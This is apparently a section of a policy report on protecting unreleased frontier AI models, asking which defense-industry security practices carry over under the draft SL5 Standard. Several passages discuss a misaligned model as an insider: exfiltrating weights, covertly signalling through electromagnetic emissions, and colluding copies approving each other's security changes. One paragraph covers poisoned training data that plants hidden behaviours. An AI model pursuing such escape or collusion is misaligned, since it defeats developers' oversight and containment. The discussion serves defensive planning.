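The obvious fix is to base protection on what a model can do rather than on whether it is on sale. OpenAI's safety policy partly does this by requiring extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches, or is likely to reach, its highest danger level, "Critical", even if OpenAI never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* objects that the policy gives little detail about these safeguards, and that a model nobody tests can't trigger them.

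AI Frontiers predicts that developers will keep their best research models for themselves, because selling them would help competitors catch up. Those models would then stay under strict rules for a long time. The developer would have a commercial reason to guard them, but less reason to pay for measures that slow its research. According to AI Frontiers, no single company could probably afford SL5 protection. Both AI Frontiers and *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommend government help.

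### Powerful systems that the public can't see

Treating unreleased models as defense secrets could hide them from people who have good reason to know about them. AI Frontiers, which calls for better protection of these models, also warns that the public, lawmakers and outside auditors can't see the dangers they pose. A developer might use a model for months to write its code and train other models while outsiders judge the company by an older product.

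*Dawn of the "national security" tier of AI*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that the government will eventually reserve every model above a certain level of ability for national security, perhaps through a kind of nationalization. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in a 2025 essay that building the most advanced AI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, because few experts could check whether the system was under control and a small group could gain enormous power over everyone else.

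Secret weapons programs raise the same concern, and Congress deals with it by letting some members and cleared staff examine the programs. But an internal AI model, unlike a secret bomber, may help design its successor or run the company that built it. A handful of cleared inspectors might miss a hidden fault in the model that thousands of outside researchers would have found.

Advocates reply that a developer can hide a model's weights and methods without hiding that the model exists or what it can do. AI Frontiers proposes that the government require developers to report on their most capable internal models and on how they use and secure them, and that federal testers examine models earlier in development. It compares this to the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which apply even though the laboratories sell nothing to the public. The Cipher Brief argues for the same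 step on security grounds, because without it Chinese hackers might know more about American internal models than American officials do.

Some of this already happens. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists the models it uses internally, though only in broad groups. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a few dozen organizations in April, it still published a system card with the results of its safety tests and a long account of how the model finds and exploits software flaws.

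## Which defense security practices carry over

Models that a developer keeps for its own staff are the easiest to secure the way a defense contractor secures a weapon, because customers don't need access to them. The draft SL5 Standard of March 2026 is the most detailed public plan for doing so. It takes many requirements directly from the government's rules for classified work and rewrites others for private companies, so it is useful evidence of which practices fit.

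### The draft SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025, wrote the draft. Lisa Thiergart leads the task force with Philip Reiner, who heads the think tank that hosts it. About 100 specialists from AI developers, government and data center companies worked on the technical side. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others, though these people don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

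The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them to work at SL5 today. The first version therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, and leaves many ordinary protections for later.

The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, the government's general catalog of security controls. Many entries have blanks for each organization to fill in. One calls for entrances with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorized person, but leaves the locations blank. The draft reprints that entry and fills in the blank with every entrance and exit of the secure rooms. A developer that already follows the catalog can quickly see what SL5 would add.

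The draft's primary use case is AI research inside a company, so the authors never had to fit their rules to a public service.

### The isolated network

The draft's SL5 network is air-gapped, but it can still connect data centers to offices in other cities, such as San Francisco, over encrypted links.

The network contains weight enclaves, which hold the machines that need the weights to train, run or study a model. Each enclave is confined to one building and has no direct network link to another enclave. Every program must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs in an enclave, so staff can't type in code and run it there.

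The rules are looser in the rest of the network, where most experiments run. For example, a model in an enclave might write code to test a new training method on a much smaller model. That code then runs on a restricted machine elsewhere in the network, so researchers get results quickly and untested code never runs beside the valuable weights.

Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. The draft lets the developer set the exact limit but suggests ways to stay within it, such as sending out a model's final answer without its reasoning. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning for each 1,000-token answer, leaving out the reasoning would let 21 times as many answers through.

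The limit makes it hard to train one model in several data centers, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the weights. Under the draft, anything over the limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but they call this speculative and list the whole problem as an open question.

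AI developers have a harder time controlling incoming data than defense contractors do. A contractor can scan a disk for viruses before copying its files to a classified network. An AI developer needs trillions of words from the internet, and an attacker could have written some of them to plant a hidden behavior in the model. The draft requires the developer to hold all outside data in a separate area, screen it automatically, and have people review at least a sample of what the software flags.

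If software flagged one in 10,000 of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V3, people would have about 1.1 billion words to read, a year's work for 40 full-time readers. Some researchers concede that today's screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker. Checking incoming data therefore carries over from defense, but it works much less well for training data than for ordinary files.

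### Practices that carry over nearly intact

The military has long used two-person control for nuclear weapons, so that nobody can arm one alone. The draft requires the same control for operations on model weights and their decryption keys. A developer can enforce the rule by splitting a key so that neither half works without the other. A spy would then have to recruit or deceive two people. The rule suits AI developers well because few of their staff need to handle the weights directly.

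The secure rooms follow Intelligence Community Directive 705, the rulebook for SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell with soundproofing, and there are no windows unless safety codes require them. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is out in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked away. A developer can choose which rules to apply based on what it wants to protect. For example, soundproofing helps protect algorithmic insights, which people discuss, but not model weights, which are too large to pass on in speech.

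Computers also give off faint radio signals that can reveal the data they are handling. Government rules known as TEMPEST counter this with metal shielding, filtered power and a ban on wireless devices. The draft adopts these measures and adds shielded racks for the machines in the enclaves. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power. One reason the draft gives is that an advanced model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send a message out, a risk no bomber program faced.

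Shielding is expensive, and defense contractors question how much of it they need. The National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee brings contractors together with the government officials who run the program. At its March 2026 meeting, a contractor representative warned that a new tool for judging emission risks tended to rate every situation as high risk, which would force companies to do unnecessary construction (minutes, NISPPAC 2026).

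Data traveling between two sites has to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that if one has a hidden flaw, the other still protects the data. The NSA calls this the Rule of Two. Developers can buy certified commercial devices, but the NSA's own top-rated ones are available only to the government and its contractors.

The draft mostly follows existing NIST guidance on the supply chain. The developer keeps a list of its suppliers, checks parts for counterfeits and makes subcontractors follow the same rules. The guidance recommends using several suppliers where possible, which is difficult for AI chips. Anthropic uses chips designed by Google, Amazon and Nvidia, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them.

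Insider-threat programs carry over too. A cleared contractor has to combine information from its security, legal and personnel departments, because one department may notice unusual downloads while another knows that the same employee is angry about a missed promotion. An AI developer can do the same, but state privacy laws restrict how closely employers may monitor their staff. The draft leaves open how well such a program could work in California, where most leading developers are based.

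These practices depend on controlling a building and the people in it, so they fit an internal model in a few buildings much better than a public one in many rented data centers. They don't depend on who owns the secret, how often the model changes or whether the company publishes research.

### Private vetting instead of clearances

A developer can't apply for government clearances to protect its own commercial secrets, so the draft replaces them with five sensitivity levels that the company assigns itself. The first covers ordinary office access, and the fifth is for custodians of the model weights.

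Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the questionnaire for government clearance applicants. The company checks the answers against records that a private employer may lawfully use. At the top two levels, it also interviews the employee and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts, and those at the fifth accept some restrictions after they leave the company.

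The draft's escort rule seems unworkable as written. All the workplaces on the SL5 network are in secure rooms, which only people at the fifth level may enter without an escort. A developer with 500 researchers on the network would have to vet them all as weight custodians or escort them all day, which would take 100 escorts at one for every five researchers. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, apparently a later working draft and not an official release, refers only to unescorted access to the enclaves. If the final standard does the same throughout, most of the problem goes away.

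Private vetting is attractive partly because the official process is slow. ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026 that contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the final decision 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days. These averages cover every case, while older official figures covered only the fastest 90 percent, so comparing the two would exaggerate any slowdown.

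The government isn't satisfied with clearance times either. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) sets a target of 75 days for high-risk positions, which include those needing a Top Secret clearance. Even the fastest 90 percent of those cases averaged 148 days in early 2026.

An engineer who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day Opus 4.6 came out would, on average, have received it in October, four months after the release of Fable 5. But about 80 percent of the people the government vets can start work after a preliminary check, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), which has data from only about half of agencies. A developer could likewise give new staff less sensitive work while it finishes vetting them.

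A senior official told the March meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, according to NISPPAC. The investigations may still be useful, because people who expect to fail may never apply.

### What private vetting cannot see

A private employer can check an applicant's court records, degrees and past jobs, but it can't search the files of intelligence agencies. Those files might show that a foreign intelligence service has tried to recruit the applicant or employs one of their old friends. This is probably the most useful information for a company worried about spies.

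The government also keeps checking people after it grants them a clearance. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled in its continuous vetting system, according to ClearanceJobs. The FBI is also extending a service that matches fingerprints to report new arrests. A private employer that repeats its checks every 13 months could miss an arrest for most of a year. Lying to government investigators is also a federal crime, while someone who lies on a company's form mainly risks losing the job.

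California law also complicates background checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate's character must tell the candidate, get written permission and supply a copy of the report on request. Khawam and Schnabel quote Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, telling a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. A spy could ask for the report and learn what the investigators had found.

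Khawam and Schnabel suggest the government do the sensitive part of the check and give the company only a recommendation. Nuclear power plants are a partial precedent because they send workers' fingerprints to the FBI through their regulator. Congress could also override the state rules for a small number of sensitive jobs.

Either change would make mistakes harder for employees to correct. Before a contractor's employee loses a clearance, a separate Pentagon legal office reviews the statement of reasons. In one recent year, it reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90, about 9 percent, as factually or legally wrong, according to NISPPAC. A researcher turned away on a secret recommendation would need similar protection, which the draft's five levels don't provide.

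### Citizenship and compartments

In the 2025 talk on data center security, Thiergart argued that AI developers don't have time to switch to a staff of US citizens. Many of their technical employees are foreigners, perhaps including some in critical positions whom the companies could not replace. No company publishes how many foreigners it employs. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, but that group includes many US citizens.

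Requiring employees to be citizens works only if enough citizens have the necessary skills, which is true for most aircraft work but probably not for frontier AI research. It is also a crude way to screen out spies. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging spies in American history, were citizens with clearances. Citizenship is still relevant, because a foreign government can pressure an employee's relatives in its country, and American investigators often can't check records there.

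The alternative is to look at each person's ties and at how much harm their access could do. One section of the weapons export rules already does something similar for certain transfers, based on whether an employee regularly travels to particular countries, keeps in contact with their agents or has business there. Khawam and Schnabel would apply light checks to most AI staff and the strictest to the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards. Developers might still have to keep Chinese nationals out of tests designed to draw weapons data from a model, because the government's policy is to deny them licenses for such data. The draft standard also sets levels by access, but it leaves open how to screen foreign citizens equally rigorously.

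Thiergart also doubted that developers could persuade their best engineers to move to data centers in the desert. The draft largely avoids this problem by letting engineers work in secure city offices connected to distant machines, though they would still have to give up remote work.

Strict compartments are harder to adapt. In many secret programs, people know only about their own part of the work, and Thiergart believes this would make AI research far too slow. Suppose a developer has 200 researchers who can all talk to one another, which makes 19,900 possible pairs. If it divides them into ten closed teams of 20, only 1,900 pairs remain. One spy would then learn roughly a tenth as much, but about 90 percent of the original pairs could no longer combine their ideas.

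The Manhattan Project also had to choose between restricting information and letting scientists share it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. At the Los Alamos laboratory, Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to let senior scientists discuss the whole problem, and many of them thought this sped up the work. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

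Nobody has publicly measured how much compartments would hinder an AI developer's work, so Thiergart's view is informed opinion. The effect also depends on what the company is protecting. Researchers can use a model without reading its weights, so a strict compartment around the weights hinders them little. Compartments around training methods would have to be larger or fewer, because researchers can't easily improve a method without knowing how it works.

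### Deciding what to protect, and approving the rooms

In the classification system, an authorized official decides what is secret. The draft gives this decision to the developer, which sets a capability threshold and protects any model that passes it. Protection also covers research and software that could help an adversary build a similar model, as well as the model's outputs, because someone could use them for distillation.

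A threshold avoids the legal problem of government ownership and tracks danger better than a list of subjects would. But the developer has a reason to set it high, since every model above it becomes slower and more expensive to work with. The developer may also learn too late that a model has crossed the threshold. Developers can't fully measure what a model can do until they have trained it, and by then the weights may have spent months on ordinary machines. To be safe, a developer would have to predict which models will cross the threshold and train them in an enclave from the start.

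Under the draft, the developer also approves its own secure rooms. Its chief security officer or site security manager inspects and accredits them, whereas a government official does this for a SCIF. The draft raises the question of whether such self-certification gives any meaningful assurance. Self-assessment has a discouraging record among defense suppliers and hospitals.

The main argument for it is speed. According to NISPPAC, a contractor representative told the March meeting that government accreditation of a facility takes 12 to 18 months, but DCSA takes an average of 64 days to authorize a classified computer system. The government has begun to loosen its practice slightly. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas, rooms where classified material may be left outside a safe, if they follow DCSA's procedures.

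DCSA can still inspect those contractors' rooms later and withdraw a clearance, but under the draft, nobody outside the company oversees an AI developer that approves its own room. An independent inspector could provide that oversight without much delay, since one approval can cover many models.

### Help that only a government can give

Some defense practices depend on powers or knowledge that no company has. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave several agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include intelligence about threats, joint test attacks, help vetting staff, and the kind of technical support that defense contractors receive. For instance, the NSA already offers those contractors a free service that blocks connections to known malicious sites.

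Threat intelligence could help a developer act before an attack. For example, an agency might learn that a foreign service is trying to recruit the developer's engineers or has found a flaw in network equipment the developer uses. Such warnings are often classified, so Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes faster clearances for a few people at each developer, who could then receive the details.

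Nevo also wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to test strategically important AI systems by attacking them every three months, with the companies' defenses running as usual. The attackers would use secret software flaws, break into buildings, deceive employees and sometimes start with a real employee's password. Commercial testers can do some of this, but they don't have the secret flaws or the experience of running such operations abroad.

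These tests would provide evidence that is almost entirely missing today. A company can have every listed control in place and still have a weakness that an attack will often expose. But a quarterly exercise is much smaller than the billion-dollar, multiyear operation that SL5 is meant to withstand, so a developer that passed couldn't be sure of stopping one. Agencies might also hold back their best methods, because using a secret flaw in a test risks revealing it.

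The developer would also have to trust the agencies, which would learn where its defenses are weak and might gain access to its weights or its customers' data. Anthropic has reason to hesitate, since the NSA belongs to the department that excluded it from defense work. The White House memo makes that trust harder because it requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies, though it allows temporary exceptions, including for testing and for sharing threat intelligence.

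Nevo's most expensive proposal, at tens of billions of dollars, is for the government to own the SL5 data centers and run them jointly with companies, as it does with some national laboratories. Small pilot sites would come first, and could also provide emergency secure housing for a model that proved more dangerous than expected after training.

Resident inspection is another practice that needs the government. The Defense Contract Management Agency stations staff in contractors' plants, and they can refuse a product that doesn't meet the contract. At an AI developer, a resident inspector could check that two people approve each copy of the weights and that nobody has run a cable across the air gap. Frequent changes would be less of a problem than they are for an inspector who visits once a year, because the resident inspector would be there when they happened.

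The agency's authority comes from the contract, so it would not extend to a developer's commercial models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better example to follow. It buys nothing from nuclear power plants, but it can keep resident inspectors at every operating plant because Congress made it the industry's regulator. Placing inspectors at AI developers would require either the companies' consent or a similar law. The government might also struggle to hire inspectors, since people who understand these systems can earn far more at the companies they would inspect.

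### Models as insiders

The draft treats a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues say that defenses against spies would also help against such a model, but this version has no measures designed specifically for it.

Air gaps and hardware limits on outgoing data carry over to AI companies because they work the same way whether a person or a model is trying to get the weights out. Practices that rely on human nature carry over poorly. A company can't check a model's finances or interview its friends, and the threat of prison doesn't deter a model. The company also can't keep the model away from the weights, because the model runs on them.

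Two-person control also needs a new rule. If one copy of a model writes a change to the security software and another copy approves it, the approval isn't an independent check, since both copies may share the same hidden fault. A person or a quite different model would have to give the second approval.

Thiergart said in 2025 that no containment could hold a superintelligent system forever. On this view, strong containment is meant to give researchers time to find a better solution.

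### What is in use and what is only on paper

Governments have used secure rooms, TEMPEST shielding, clearances and two-person control for decades. AI developers have publicly confirmed only a few comparable measures. Anthropic controls outgoing data and unapproved programs, and in May 2025 it announced that two people must authorize access to model weights. These measures are much weaker than they would be inside an air-gapped network, because the company still serves the public over the internet.

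No developer is known to have built an SL5 network or a weight enclave as the draft describes them. The task force's host says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that on the present course AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches it. Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers with developers, according to MATS, a research training program. The chips the draft calls for don't exist yet, and the five vetting levels and RAND's secure inference center are still proposals.

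The table below gives an assessment of whether each practice could work, not whether any developer has adopted it. Internal models are those that only a developer's staff use, and public models are those on sale to anyone.

| Practice | What it assumes | Internal models | Public models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-person control | Few people need to handle the secret directly | Survives | Survives for staff; can't cover customers' requests |
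| Shielded, guarded rooms | The company controls the building | Survives | Changes: outside hosts must build and guard them |
| Protection against emissions | The equipment stays in a space the company can shield | Survives | Survives, but costs more across many sites |
| Paired encryptors | Data travels between a few known sites | Survives | Survives between data centers; fails for customers' connections |
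| Supply-chain checks | The buyer can inspect and reject parts | Survives, with few chipmakers to choose from | Changes: hosts must do much of the checking |
| Insider-threat program | The employer can monitor its staff | Survives, within state privacy law | Changes: must include hosts' staff |
| Air gap | Nobody outside needs a live connection | Survives | Fails |
| Limit on outgoing data | The secret is much larger than the normal output | Survives for weights; fails for insights | Mostly fails |
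| Government clearances | The staff work with government secrets | Changes: private vetting, ideally with government help | Changes in the same way |
| Citizen-only staffing | Enough citizens have the skills | Fails; risk-based vetting can replace it | Fails; risk-based vetting can replace it |
| Strict compartments | People can work without knowing what others know | Changes: strict for weights, looser for methods | Changes in the same way |
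| Classification | The government owns or controls the information | Changes: a capability threshold | Changes: a threshold can limit which models go on sale |
| Government approval of rooms | A contract gives officials authority | Changes: self-approval, or an independent inspector | Changes: must also cover hosts' rooms |
| Approval of a fixed system | Changes are rare | Changes: approve the site and the process | Changes in the same way |
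| Review before publication | The reviewer can recognize a dangerous secret | Changes: companies mostly do this themselves | Changes: safety findings should still come out |
| Government test attacks | The company consents or the law requires it | Survives | Survives, with safeguards for customers' data |
| Resident inspectors | A contract or law lets them in | Changes: needs consent or a new law | Changes: must also reach outside hosts |
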